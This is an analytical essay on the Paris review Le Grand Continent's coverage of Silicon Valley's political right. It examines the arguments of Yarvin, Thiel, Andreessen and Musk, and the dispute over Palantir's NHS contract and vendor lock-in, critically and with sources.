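# Le Grand Continent on Silicon Valley's political turn: Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Yarvin and techno-accelerationism

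## Le Grand Continent and its series on the American tech right

*Le Grand Continent* is a Paris-based review of geopolitics and ideas. The think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques has published it online since April 2019, and it appears in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Polish. Much of its output has nothing to do with Silicon Valley. In October 2026, its home page carried pieces on Brazilian evangelicals, an Italian truckers' strike and French debt.

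Le Grand Continent also runs a long series on the tech right, meaning the American technology founders, investors and writers who moved to the political right, many as allies of Donald Trump. The editors translate their manifestos and publish them with commentary, and have interviewed one of the best-known authors for more than three hours. They conclude that the companies that build AI and software for the state now hold power that used to belong to governments. Some French critics think the series spreads the ideas as much as it explains them.

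### The people and the money

The founders are usually listed as Gilles Gressani, who directs the review; Mathéo Malik, its editor-in-chief; and Pierre Ramond. All three were students at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a small and very selective Paris school that trains many French academics, when they started the think tank in 2017. In *Sans autre forme de procès…*, their reply to a hostile article of 30 January 2026 in the online journal AOC, Le Grand Continent's editors add a fourth founder, Ramona Bloj, and complain that the article's author had erased her. Bloj, who did not study at the ENS, is also editor-in-chief (the title evidently has two holders) and head of development.

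The review still has close ties to the school, where it holds a public debate every Tuesday and has founded a new institute. By the editors' count, more than 1,000 academics from over forty countries have written for it.

The editors say categorically that the review has grown without a big patron, subsidies or advertising, and that its subscribers fund it. *Le Grand Continent, ou la géopolitique mondaine des petits Machiavel*, by the hostile blogger letempsdessalauds, looks at the summit that the review holds each winter in a grand hotel in the Aosta Valley for nearly two hundred politicians, executives and intellectuals. The summit's listed partners include the insurer Axa, the water and waste company Veolia, the stock-exchange group Euronext and the missile maker MBDA. The blogger gives no sums, and the list doesn't refute the editors, since sponsors could be paying for the summit while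 subscribers pay for the review. But "no big patron" is too favourable a description of the whole enterprise, and MBDA's sponsorship is relevant when the review covers defence software.

### Neoreaction and accelerationism

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement that began on *Unqualified Reservations*, a blog that the American programmer Curtis Yarvin started in 2007 under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. He proposed abolishing democracy and running the state like a company. In 2012 Nick Land, a British former philosophy professor, published a series of posts titled "The Dark Enlightenment", which became the movement's other name. For years it remained a counter-culture of blogs, forums, memes and trolling, and most of its authors wrote under pseudonyms.

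Land is also the main source of accelerationism in the sense used here, the view that technology and capitalism should go faster, free of political restraint. According to Annahar's *The Dark Enlightenments*, an English-language account of the movement, accelerationists see democracy as a brake or a parasite on technological development.

Neoreaction is a view about who should rule, while accelerationism is a view about how fast change should go and who may slow it down. Land holds both views because he thinks democracy slows change, but an investor can want speed without wanting a king. "Techno-accelerationism", the Silicon Valley form, includes people who want both and people who want only speed. Some writers deliberately combine the two ideas. Durand Folco (2026), in *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, looks for the roots of what many commentators now call technofascism in "neoreactionary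 accelerationism". The editors of *Le Grand Continent* prefer the term "techno-Caesarism", by which they mean concentrating power in one leader backed by technology companies.

The fullest definition of neoreaction to come out of the review's circle is the work of Arnaud Miranda, a political theorist born in 1997 who teaches at Sciences Po, the Paris political science university. Miranda (2026), in *Les Lumières sombres*, a reworked doctoral thesis of 159 pages, inspects the main authors one by one. Boussac, in *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, a review of the book from June 2026, lists the five principles that Miranda finds underneath them:

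1. Humanity has natural hierarchies of sex, race and social rank.
2. Human beings are by nature violent and warlike.
3. Democracy is inefficient and corrupt.
4. Individuals and groups have a right to secede, that is, to break with the state and found a new political community.
5. Technological progress deserves great confidence.

A nineteenth-century French royalist could have agreed with the first three principles. The other two, secession and faith in machines, are an odd addition because older reactionaries tended to want people to stay where they were and distrusted factories. Together, the five principles point to what Miranda describes as a world in which people are no longer citizens of a common political community but customers of a company-state, which they accept by contract. Secession then replaces voting, and people who dislike the service leave.

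It is much less clear how many people hold all five. Boussac finds the body of writing often incoherent and at times contradictory. Its contributors include social-media personalities such as Bronze Age Pervert, who care mostly about race, sex and the genetic regeneration of the West, and financiers such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, who promote the movement and supply some of its ideas. The European Review of Books' *Les lumières sombres*, a short notice of Miranda's book, calls the movement "a bizarre constellation of ideologies" that share one aim, to destroy liberal democracy by converting elites.

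Boussac also questions Miranda's classification, which separates neoreactionaries from the alt-right (the online far right of the 2010s), techno-libertarians, paleoconservatives and other groups. Recent historians of the American right have stressed how easily people and ideas move between such groups. The five principles are therefore best read as describing a family resemblance, since a person can show one or two of the traits, typically the faith in technology, without the rest. An investor who shares some of them does not necessarily want a monarchy.

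### From a web series to a manifesto collection

In their reply to AOC, *Le Grand Continent*'s editors date their explicit work on neoreaction to more than a year before early 2026. By 28 February 2025, the site carried an article titled "Preparing for Empire: Curtis Yarvin, prophet of the Dark Enlightenment". That date comes from *Pourquoi ce dossier* (2025), published by Divergences, a small anarchist web review. Its editors explain that a piece in *Le Monde* led them to *Le Grand Continent*, and that they then found the original of a translated interview and compiled their own dossier. This small episode shows how such texts circulate, with a national newspaper pointing to *Le Grand Continent* and a third publication passing the material on.

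Yarvin came to the review's office in the Latin Quarter soon afterwards. Le Grand Continent published the first part of the conversation online on 5 April 2025 as *l’intellectuel organique de la contre-révolution trumpiste* (2025). The title presents Yarvin as an important figure, since "organic intellectual" is the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term for a thinker who gives a social group its self-understanding. The introduction wryly concedes that Yarvin doesn't have all the answers, but says he is often the answer for readers who are stunned by the Trump administration and unsure where to begin.

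The same month brought the review's fourth paper volume, from the publisher Gallimard. Its editor was Giuliano da Empoli, a novelist and former adviser to Italian politicians, who had also edited the second volume, Da Empoli (2023), in *Fractures de la guerre étendue*. This time Da Empoli (2025), in *L'empire de l'ombre* ("The Empire of Shadow"), assembled fifteen items over 280 pages, counting the introduction and the afterword. Four of them, printed one after another, come from American technology:

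- Yarvin's "Un manifeste formaliste", under both his own name and Moldbug's;
- "Manifeste du mouvement techno optimiste" by Andreessen, a venture capitalist, whose English original dates from 2023;
- "La loi fondamentale de l'IA" by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI;
- "L'éducation d'un libertarien" by Thiel, the investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, from 2009.

Andreessen's manifesto is in the book. The editors say the central dossier is titled "Archives of the techno-Caesarist elites: manifestos of the new Silicon Valley". The library catalogue that lists the contents doesn't mark where the dossier starts and stops, but it probably consists of these four texts, since they fit the title and the texts on either side don't. Elon Musk, the most famous member of the tech right, has no text in the volume. Altman does, though including him is a stretch. Because the heading covers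 both Yarvin and the head of OpenAI, it is a better guide to who holds power in technology than to who agrees with whom.

The other contributors vary widely in background and politics. Lorenzo Castellani, a historian of political institutions, writes on "reactionary acceleration", and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, on Silicon Valley's "permanent coup d'état". The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the future of AI depends on human choices. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, writes on reform. Vladislav Surkov, for years a Kremlin ideologist, appears just before Svetlana Tikhanovskaya, the exiled leader of the Belarusian opposition.

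The volume as a whole is clearly not an endorsement. Da Empoli describes it as a handbook for citizens who refuse to see Europe become a vassal, on the principle that "all resistance begins with knowledge". The dossier's introductory text presents the manifestos as material to study in order to prepare a response. Le Grand Continent's *Avant-première de l’Empire de l’ombre* (2025) announced a launch debate, two days before the book reached the shops, with a panel of journalists, essayists and researchers on the question "Have the techno-Caesarists already defeated us?" On 13 May 2025, more than five weeks after the Yarvin interview went online, the review held an evening at the ENS on Covid conspiracy theories, partly to put the interview in context, because Yarvin had given the pandemic a central place in the new Trumpism.

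### The coverage in 2026

Miranda's book came out on 22 January 2026 as the first title in the Bibliothèque de géopolitique, a new series that Gallimard runs jointly with the review. The launch leaflet, Le Grand Continent's *Une nouvelle Bibliothèque consacrée à la géopolitique*, counts more than 3,500 contributions to the review since 2019. It traces the series back to Gallimard's Bibliothèque des Idées of 1927, which published the first books of Jean-Paul Sartre and Raymond Aron, and says the series aims to help build a "contemporary canon". The book studies the neoreactionaries and includes passages from their texts. Associating it with a canon could suggest approval of Yarvin, but the leaflet warns that the neoreactionaries' wildest dreams may become everyone's reality.

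Several pieces that spring scrutinized individual founders. Le Grand Continent's *L'hérésie américaine* (2026), published on 14 March, is an essay by Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI. Benanti argues that Thiel's religion is a heresy and not Christianity. A Spanish version appeared the next day. On 18 March the review published an interview with the doctoral supervisor of Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, to check whether Karp had been a pupil of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The check was useful because Karp has claimed this more than once.

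In August the review published a free "Vocabulary of the far right" by sociologists, historians, political scientists and linguists from across Europe. Its tenth entry, Le Grand Continent's *Illibéralisme* (2026), by Arsenio Cuenca, traces a genealogy from post-war conservatives to the neoreactionaries of Silicon Valley. A month later, Le Grand Continent's *La contre-révolution culturelle est un échec* (2026) examined the limits of the whole populist project, which on its account runs into an insurmountable anthropological paradox. The title translates as "The cultural counter-revolution is a failure", whereas in spring 2025 the editors were asking whether they had already lost.

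### How the review marks what it prints

The editors consider labels important. They use the heading "Pièces de doctrine" for policy thinking, including texts by democratic decision-makers, and "Archives et discours" for documents and speeches that readers should study. In the reply to AOC, they insist that no neoreactionary text has ever appeared under "Pièces de doctrine". Sepia pages mark the difference between the two headings, and portraits of neoreactionary authors carry a glitch, a deliberate digital distortion.

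The distinction is real, and an attentive subscriber will learn it. Someone who arrives from a search engine or a shared link may not, because a sepia page can also suggest a venerable document. The two headings also leave unclear how to treat an interview, where Yarvin is a guest answering questions rather than the author of an archival text.

In an annotated translation, the review prints a political text in full and sets its own remarks beside each passage, which is a stronger safeguard than the colour of the page. Palantir posted a manifesto of twenty-two points on X on 18 April 2026. Within two days, Miranda and Gressani (2026) had translated and annotated it in *Le manifeste de Palantir pour la domination*, under a series heading about the intellectual sources of Trump's "cultural revolution". They trace Palantir's complaint about the "tyranny of apps" to Thiel's book *Zero to One*,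 which contrasts radical invention with the mere conquest of existing markets. They also note that, in the call for universal national service, Karp is more moderate than Yarvin, who wants no republican justification for power at all.

Miranda and Gressani also say that they read Karp for hidden meaning. They borrow from the political philosopher Leo Strauss the idea that a text can have an exoteric level, for everyone, and an esoteric one, for those who know how to read it. On their reading, Karp uses the language of democracy on the surface and hides a plan to remake the American state beneath it. Readers can't check this interpretation against the text, as they can a comment about *Zero to One* placed next to the passage it discusses, because any moderate sentence can count as camouflage. The commentary is better supported when it brings in facts from outside the text. Beside the first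 point, on the moral debt that Silicon Valley's engineers supposedly owe their country, Miranda and Gressani note that public contracts supply more than half of Palantir's revenue.

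## What Yarvin, Thiel and Andreessen argue, and where Musk fits

Yarvin states his conclusions openly, whereas Miranda and Gressani read Karp for hidden meaning. In *Curtis Yarvin*, Gressani and Malik (2025) record his view that the pandemic had left the world ripe for monarchy. The second and third parts of their long interview appeared on 12 and 18 April 2025.

### Yarvin's case for a monarch

Yarvin says his theory is close to Aristotle's. He sees monarchy, oligarchy and democracy as three forces that can coexist in one state in a shifting balance. He uses "democracy" to mean the crowd, and ideas that spread in the streets without any institution's approval. He uses "monarchy" to mean power that flows from a single point, and his living example is Elon Musk rather than King Charles III. Oligarchy is the rule of a minority. To find today's oligarchy, he suggests replacing the word with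 "meritocracy", "civil society", "institutions" or "professional-managerial class", which he regards as the same thing.

Yarvin's case for monarchy is mostly about competence. He argues that oligarchies work by consensus, while armies and successful start-ups work by command. One of his examples is the Roman general Pompey, who cleared the Mediterranean of pirates in three months. Another is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and he brings it up to silence libertarians because it was a government programme. He thinks Franklin Roosevelt ran Washington by command too, and that the "deep state" is what remained of Roosevelt's personal monarchy after 1945, without the king. By 2013 the government could not build a working website for Barack Obama's health insurance law, and Obama had to call in engineers from Silicon Valley.

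Covid is Yarvin's main example of oligarchy failing. He argues that virologists decided which virology deserved money, so nobody outside the field could stop a dangerous project. He points to DEFUSE, a 2018 grant proposal for work on bat coronaviruses, and says any venture capitalist would have thrown the applicants out of the office. He does not make the common complaint about lockdowns. According to Reason's *Wait, Wasn't Peter Thiel a Libertarian?*, he was calling for an end to air travel across the Pacific and then the Atlantic eleven days after the first report of an American with the disease.

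Yarvin has a point about professions that supervise themselves, but DEFUSE is a poor example because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, rejected the proposal. He also treats a laboratory accident as settled fact, when the origin of the virus is still disputed. He argues that Covid brought Trump back, and that nobody talked about it in the 2024 campaign because it was too important to mention. By that reasoning, both silence and constant discussion would support his claim.

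Yarvin also claims that America becomes a monarchy again every 75 or 80 years, as it did under George Washington, Abraham Lincoln and Roosevelt. They took office in 1789, 1861 and 1933, which gives two gaps of 72 years, too few to establish a cycle. A monarch arriving 75 to 80 years after Roosevelt would have taken office between 2008 and 2013, roughly in Obama's first term, but Trump returned in 2025, after 92 years. Counting from Roosevelt's death in 1945 fits Trump's return better, and Yarvin does say the throne has been vacant for eighty years. By that method, however, the earlier vacancies lasted only 64 years (1797 to 1861) and 68 years (1865 to 1933), so the cycle is no longer regular.

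Roosevelt also faced effective opposition. The Supreme Court struck down central New Deal laws in 1935 and 1936, and the Senate blocked his plan to enlarge the court in 1937.

The main objection is that Yarvin's best examples are of delegated command. Pompey held a three-year commission for one task, under a law that a Roman assembly had passed. The Manhattan Project answered to an elected president and spent money that Congress had voted. These examples support giving a capable person wide powers for a set job, which democracies already do, but they don't show what happens when the person in command is bad at it and can't be removed. Yarvin addressed this problem in older blog posts. Shareholders would choose a board, the board could dismiss the CEO-monarch, and cryptographic locks on the army's weapons would keep soldiers obedient to the board, which puts a great deal of trust in the locks.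 In the interview, he supplies the classic case against hereditary rule himself when he calls *The New York Times* a hereditary monarchy and blames its decline on a weak young heir.

The interviewers don't challenge Yarvin much in the first part of the interview. They admit they have trouble seeing the link between the pandemic and monarchy, but they don't question his 75-year cycle or his claim that Stanley Levison, a former Communist Party financier, created the civil rights movement. Martin Luther King was already leading the Montgomery bus boycott before he met Levison.

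Later, Gressani and Malik press Yarvin harder, asking why anyone should prefer a chaotic American copy of a system China already has. He concedes that China is fairly well run but calls its censorship a sign of weakness. He attributes the workers' resistance around Tiananmen in 1989 to the CIA, and they tell him nothing supports the theory. When he praises Taliban government, they remind him of Afghan women, and he replies that this is what real decolonisation looks like.

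The interviewers' best challenge to Yarvin concerns Europe. He says America should not care who governs France as long as it can buy French wine. They answer that Vice-President JD Vance has backed Germany's far-right AfD, and that the administration is fighting European rules on personal data because those rules threaten its allies' businesses. They add that El Salvador's president can do as he likes at home partly because the rest of the world doesn't run on Salvadoran software. Yarvin concedes the point and says the contradiction between national sovereignty and digital dominance will define the coming decades.

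He said there was no rivalry between Trump and Musk, but they fell out in public less than two months later. He also expected the war in Ukraine to be over by the end of spring 2025, and it was not.

### Thiel: from leaving politics to the Antichrist

Thiel's argument has changed more over the years. In "The Education of a Libertarian" (2009), which the review reprinted, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He reasoned that majorities vote for welfare and regulation, so libertarians would keep losing elections. He argued that they should instead build places beyond the reach of politics, in cyberspace, in outer space or on floating ocean settlements. Shekhovtsov, in *Antichrists and Empires*, notes that Thiel had already described PayPal as the instrument of a new world currency. But the escape Thiel proposed never happened. Palantir, which he had co-founded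 in 2003, kept selling to governments, and he later financed politicians.

In "The Straussian Moment", a darker essay published in 2007, Thiel argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had discredited the Enlightenment's bargain, under which people stop fighting over religion and human nature and get on with trade. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party, held that politics always comes back to friends and enemies. Thiel took this view seriously but thought that a politics of enemies could end in nuclear war. Following Leo Strauss, he looked instead to discreet action behind the façade of liberal institutions, and he preferred secret cooperation between intelligence services to debates at the United Nations.

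The essay also draws on René Girard, a French thinker who taught at Stanford. Girard held that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals, and that archaic societies stopped the resulting violence by turning on a scapegoat. He argued that Christianity revealed the scapegoat's innocence, so scapegoating could no longer stop the violence.

In January 2025, ten days before Trump's inauguration, Thiel wrote in the *Financial Times* that Trump's return would be an apocalypse in the original Greek sense of an unveiling. He argued that the old regime of media, universities and officials had kept secrets about Covid, the Kennedy assassination and Jeffrey Epstein, and that the internet had beaten it. The review took up the essay the same day, and Yarvin cites Thiel's etymology with approval. Later events have weakened his argument. In July 2025 Trump's own Justice Department declined to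 release more of its Epstein files, and Congress had to pass a law to get them.

On 26 January 2026, as La Vie des idées (2026) recounts, Thiel spoke at the Institut de France, the home of the French academies, at the end of a seminar series on the future of democracy. *Le Grand Continent* published his notes with commentary. He presented himself much as he had in his San Francisco lectures, of which Reason (2025) obtained recordings: as a "humble classical liberal" whose one deviation is that he worries about the Antichrist. His argument runs like this:

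1. Nuclear war, runaway AI, engineered pathogens and environmental collapse could each destroy civilisation.
2. No country can remove such a danger alone, because another country can carry on with the technology. So people reach for "one-world governance", as Thiel put it in an interview that his friend Lonsdale, in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, quotes.
3. A world government that wants to rule out every catastrophe has to control all innovation, since any laboratory might produce the next danger.
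4. Nobody could leave such a government or compete with it, and progress would stop.
5. Christian prophecy already describes a ruler who wins the world by promising "peace and safety". That ruler is the Antichrist.

For Thiel, the Antichrist of this century would therefore be a protector rather than the mad scientist earlier ages might have imagined. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked*, reports that Thiel names the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the Antichrist's "legionnaires", people who prepare the way without knowing it. In Thiel's view, humanity faces two bad outcomes, the one-world state and Armageddon. He hopes to avoid both through a *katechon*, the "restrainer" in Saint Paul's letters, an idea he took from Schmitt.

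Readers can follow Thiel's argument without sharing his faith. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview transcript, he agrees that the prophecy is valid or at least useful, so the Antichrist can stand for a type of regime. The French essayist Jacques Attali summarises Thiel's hopes for technology as an end to scarcity, then immortality and the Kingdom of God on Earth. Anyone who expects that much will see stagnation as a catastrophe in its own right.

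Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from regulating a danger to controlling everything. Lichtenberg replies that the Paris climate agreement sets targets which national parliaments and courts carry out, under governments that voters can dismiss. States have also limited the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century without a world government. Thiel could answer that these arrangements have gaps, which is true, and that anyone who wants complete safety will have to go further. But few regulators ask for complete safety. Yudkowsky comes closest, since he has called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI that states would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Thunberg and the European Union's AI Act should not be grouped with him.

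Lichtenberg (2026) complains in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate Thiel's companies. The argument could still be sound even though it suits Thiel. Lichtenberg's more serious charge is that the theory ends discussion, because nobody can bargain over the details of a rule with someone they regard as a servant of the Antichrist.

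### Benanti and Leslie reply to Thiel

Paolo Benanti's essay on Thiel's heresy came out in March 2026, just before Thiel lectured on the Antichrist in Rome. Its headline asked whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Yuin Labs' *Termites*, an unsigned essay, explains that the headline echoes a title by Simone de Beauvoir and was not a call to burn anyone. Thiel still complained, in an article for the American magazine *First Things* that July, about a priest who had not attended the lectures and wondered about burning him. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces part of the article.

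In Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*, the Vatican journalist Sandro Magister summarises Benanti's argument that real power in the digital age lies in controlling "the means of imitation and connection". On this account, Thiel saw that before most people did and concluded from Girard that society is a crowd of imitators who can't govern themselves, so an elite with the right machines must govern them. By this reasoning, a government that buys Palantir's software tacitly accepts this view of society. Benanti adds that Thiel sees history as cycles of violence and rebirth, whereas Christians expect an event that redeems and ends history.

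According to Magister's summary, Benanti says Thiel expects salvation only from "a despotic world government", which is what Thiel says he fears. Benanti could point to "The Straussian Moment", where Thiel favoured a hidden global network of intelligence services, and to Palantir, which serves such agencies. This evidence supports a charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't prove that Thiel secretly wants the regime he calls the Antichrist's.

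In Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power*, Paul Leslie, a former student of Girard, accuses Thiel and Vance of misusing Girard. Leslie is equally unpersuaded by critics who trace Thiel's right-wing politics back to Girard, and thinks both sides are looking for a single idea that explains everything. Lawtoo (2026), in *Le cas Peter Thiel*, also finds Thiel's reading of Girard contestable, but still uses the theory of imitation to explain Thiel's career. Girard's theory that frightened societies blame their troubles on a few individuals also suggests that Thiel ought to hesitate before naming a young climate activist as a soldier of the Antichrist.

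### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 is a long series of short assertions, most of them beginning "We believe". Its core argument is economic, and it invokes neither the Antichrist nor a king. "Societies, like sharks, grow or die," Andreessen writes, and growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argues, it must come from technology. He considers free markets the best way to produce technology, because they use knowledge that no planner has and discipline sellers who fail their customers. Inventors keep very little of the gain, he adds, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that about 98 per cent of the value of a new technology goes to the rest of society.

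Andreessen treats AI as a universal problem solver that could find cures and prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder".

In the next section, on enemies, Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists stagnation, bureaucracy, central planning and the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used. He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "existential risk". He thus counts much of the research on AI's dangers as part of this campaign before answering any of it.

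Andreessen is right that delay has victims who are easy to overlook. A patient who dies waiting for a drug never appears in a report on the drug's side effects. But he goes too far in objecting to "any" slowdown, because he counts the deaths that slower AI would cause and leaves out those it would prevent. His own example of car crashes shows the problem. Two weeks before he published, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permit later that month, while its competitor Waymo kept driving. Regulators had slowed one AI product, probably preventing injuries, and left a better one on the road.

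Andreessen's manifesto professes accelerationism and names Nick Land among its "patron saints", but it also lists authoritarianism and monopolies as enemies. Yarvin wants a monarch, and Thiel's business book *Zero to One* recommends monopoly. Yarvin told *Le Grand Continent* that Andreessen's firm had just agreed to finance his software project, Urbit, despite these differences. He also called libertarianism a terrible ideology that keeps the new elite from ruling.

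### Musk

Musk has written no comparable statement of doctrine, so readers have to rely on his posts and remarks. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) groups him with Thiel and Andreessen as men who believe their superior judgement lets them see through conventional opinion. In *Muskian Futurism*, Ranger and Ranger (2025) find several overlapping strands in the ideas around him, including futurism, cyber-libertarianism, neoreaction, white supremacism and self-interest. Cuenca and Caro, in *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, describe him as a former progressive techno-libertarian who now favours rule by an elite of technology entrepreneurs. Yarvin similarly says that Musk was a liberal centrist eight years earlier.

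Musk's clearest political argument is that people live in a bureaucracy, not a democracy, if bureaucrats are permanent and stand above the government. He makes it in a post that Yarvin quotes. Musk, who held no elected office, said much the same in the Oval Office in February 2025, while he was cutting federal agencies for Trump. Taken at face value, this is an argument for democracy, since voters choose a president and officials should do what the president asks. Yarvin uses it to argue for monarchy. The objection to Musk's version is that Americans also elect Congress, which created those agencies by law and gave them their duties. An official who follows a statute against the president's wishes may be obeying the voters' other representatives.

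Musk, Yarvin's living example of a monarch, has disappointed him. Yarvin complains that Musk's people came to Washington to save taxpayers' money, which he likens to Alaric, the Gothic king who sacked Rome in 410, coming for the shopping and the museums. He thinks they can destroy an agency but have no interest in seizing it or building a successor. He also doubts that X can replace the newspapers Musk despises.

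In December 2025 Musk posted, "The EU should be abolished and sovereignty returned to individual countries." One speaker in La Grande Conversation's *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026) suggests a practical motive, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms in the EU. The timing fits, since the European Commission had fined X 120 million euros under that law the day before his post.

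A *Le Grand Continent* article of 23 January 2025 on the "wokeism" of the right sets out a genealogy that runs from Alexander Dugin to Musk. Dugin is a Russian ultranationalist who wants an alliance of Russia and the former Soviet republics against the West. François and Nonjon (2024) record in *Alexandre Douguine, de l’eurasisme à la guerre en Ukraine* that his suspended Twitter accounts came back in the summer of 2023, after Musk had bought the network. But Musk had announced a general amnesty for suspended accounts the previous autumn, so the return of Dugin's accounts is weak evidence that Musk shares his ideas or has even read him.

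## The review's argument that technology companies are taking over state power

Contracts are a better guide to who holds power in a state than Musk's posts, and Miranda and Gressani rely on them in their commentary on Palantir's manifesto. They sum up the company's strategy as turning the state into a subsidiary of Palantir's digital infrastructure, which empties sovereignty of its democratic content. Elections could continue and ministers could keep their titles, but the company would control the systems that ministries use to learn what is happening and act on it.

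They describe the method, known in the software trade as "land and expand", in four steps:

1. Palantir accepts a small first contract. Their example is one pound from the NHS, Britain's public health service, during the pandemic.
2. It places its engineers inside the agency.
3. It organises the agency's data around its own "ontology", a proprietary model of the people, places and things that the data describe.
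4. The agency can no longer leave. This is vendor lock-in: the customer's data and working methods depend on the supplier's system.

Miranda and Gressani write that Palantir acts as a parasite that makes itself more indispensable to the state than the state's own services, and so condemns those services to disappear. This comment appears beside the manifesto's eighth point, which compares public servants' pay with that of companies. Their claim goes further than lock-in, which is not a takeover by itself, since most large organisations have some supplier they can't easily drop.

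They also place Karp in the "techno-Caesarist galaxy". But techno-Caesarism treats technology companies as the leader's instruments, whereas the subsidiary thesis says that the state belongs to a company and the leader works for it. We can tell which claim is closer to the truth by looking at who gives way when the leader and the company disagree.

### The NHS contract

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, confirmed the one-pound price to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said the government invited Palantir to Downing Street in February 2020, along with almost every other technology company with a British presence. According to Mosley, Palantir offered a free three-month trial and charged a pound only because the payment system needed a price. He compared this to a magazine subscription with the first few issues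 free. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that smaller businesses can't afford to give their services away.

Palantir's NHS contracts did grow, according to Digital Health, from £1 in March 2020 to about £1 million that July and £23 million for a two-year deal in December. In November 2023 NHS England chose a consortium led by Palantir to supply the Federated Data Platform, for up to £330 million over seven years. According to the award notice, NHS England's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2024), that sum is a forecast and not a commitment, because the NHS pays for what it uses. Palantir had to compete for this contract, but it already had more than three years' experience of NHS data.

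The platform is middleware, software that sits on top of hospital systems that can't exchange information with one another. Each hospital trust has its own copy and remains legally responsible for its data. Mosley himself used the word "ontology" for the aim of giving a patient, a nurse or an operating theatre the same definition across the country. He called the technical risk of lock-in "extremely low", saying that the data are in open formats, the code that processes them is in common languages such as Python, and the NHS owns both and can take them elsewhere. When Onwurah asked about the links to the old systems underneath, Mosley conceded that the NHS would need a substitute for those links.

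That concession matters more than the file formats, because a trust could export every record it owns and still have to rebuild the connections that keep the records up to date. As an easy exit, Mosley gave the example of a Cabinet Office system for tracking goods at the border, which he said had closed down seamlessly as far as he knew. Martin Wrigley, an MP who campaigns against Palantir's NHS role and has designed such systems for forty years, told him he had heard that Palantir resisted the closure, but neither man offered evidence.

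A better test came in autumn 2026. Powell (2026) explains in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the first three years of the contract run out in March 2027, when the government could leave. The *Financial Times* reported in early November that an official review had found it impractical to replace Palantir in the four months remaining. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove, replied in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the contract ends. Ministers still extended the contract by two years. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the health minister James Frith called the extra years "a bridge, not the destination" and warned against "over-dependence".

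The government could have given notice and kept the service running for about as long, because 24 months of bridging support from March 2027 would also have lasted until March 2029. Instead, it chose the option that leaves Palantir in a stronger position. Frith didn't say whether the company may bid for the next contract. His timetable is also tight, since the tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it starts after September, the extension will run out before the tender ends and before a new supplier has connected any hospitals. Hegarty (2026) writes in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the outcome looks "disturbingly like" the lock-in that Foxglove had warned of.

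Foxglove has a point, but the NHS case doesn't support Miranda and Gressani's claim that Palantir makes extraction impossible. Parliament investigated the contract, two committees told the government to end it, and ministers set an end date two years short of the seven-year maximum. In its *Contract explainer*, NHS England defends its own purchase by citing the limited term and exit planning as protections against lock-in. Those protections were too weak to make an exit practical in March 2027, but they give ministers a way out if they prepare for it.

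The MPs who want the government to drop Palantir also make their case without any theory about its founders. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) lists Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business alongside Palantir as suppliers the British state depends on. The committee's objection to Palantir is "not ideologically motivated", in a passage quoted in *UK lawmakers call on government to ditch Palantir NHS contract*, and doesn't concern the quality of its products. McCluggage, in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, thinks the government's dependence on Microsoft is the bigger problem. If he is right, a company can make a state dependent on it without wanting to remake the state. The remedy is then fairly ordinary: open standards, more in-house engineers and a second supplier. According to the Science and Technology Committee's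 *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government has agreed to write a strategy along those lines.

Miranda and Gressani also give an American example, which is more worrying in one respect because the city council didn't know about it. From 2012 to 2018, New Orleans used Palantir's software to identify the one per cent of residents most likely to be involved in violence. Palantir had donated the software, so the deal never went through public procurement. A free trial can therefore bypass the elected body that ought to approve it. But the city let the programme lapse within weeks of *The Verge* exposing it in 2018.

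### Da Empoli's larger claim

Da Empoli applies the argument to the whole world. According to the publisher's summary of *L'empire de l'ombre*, he and the other contributors see global hegemony in the digital infrastructure built in Silicon Valley, which is less visible than the drama of Trump and the European crisis. Prospect reports that his later book compares technology barons to warlords carving up a digital failed state.

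Da Empoli was more careful in a June 2026 interview, *L'AI è una grande partita di potere* (Peduzzi, 2026). He said AI is at heart a contest over who holds power, within what limits and with what responsibilities, even though it looks like a matter of business and innovation. He also argued that one technology has different effects in different societies, as printing did in imperial China, Reformation Europe and the Muslim world. China's rulers saw their technology founders becoming too prominent and put the companies under party control. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, vanished from public view for about three months (da Empoli said four). Da Empoli doesn't recommend China's method, but he wants Europe to show the same willingness to act, starting with the laws it already has and is afraid to apply.

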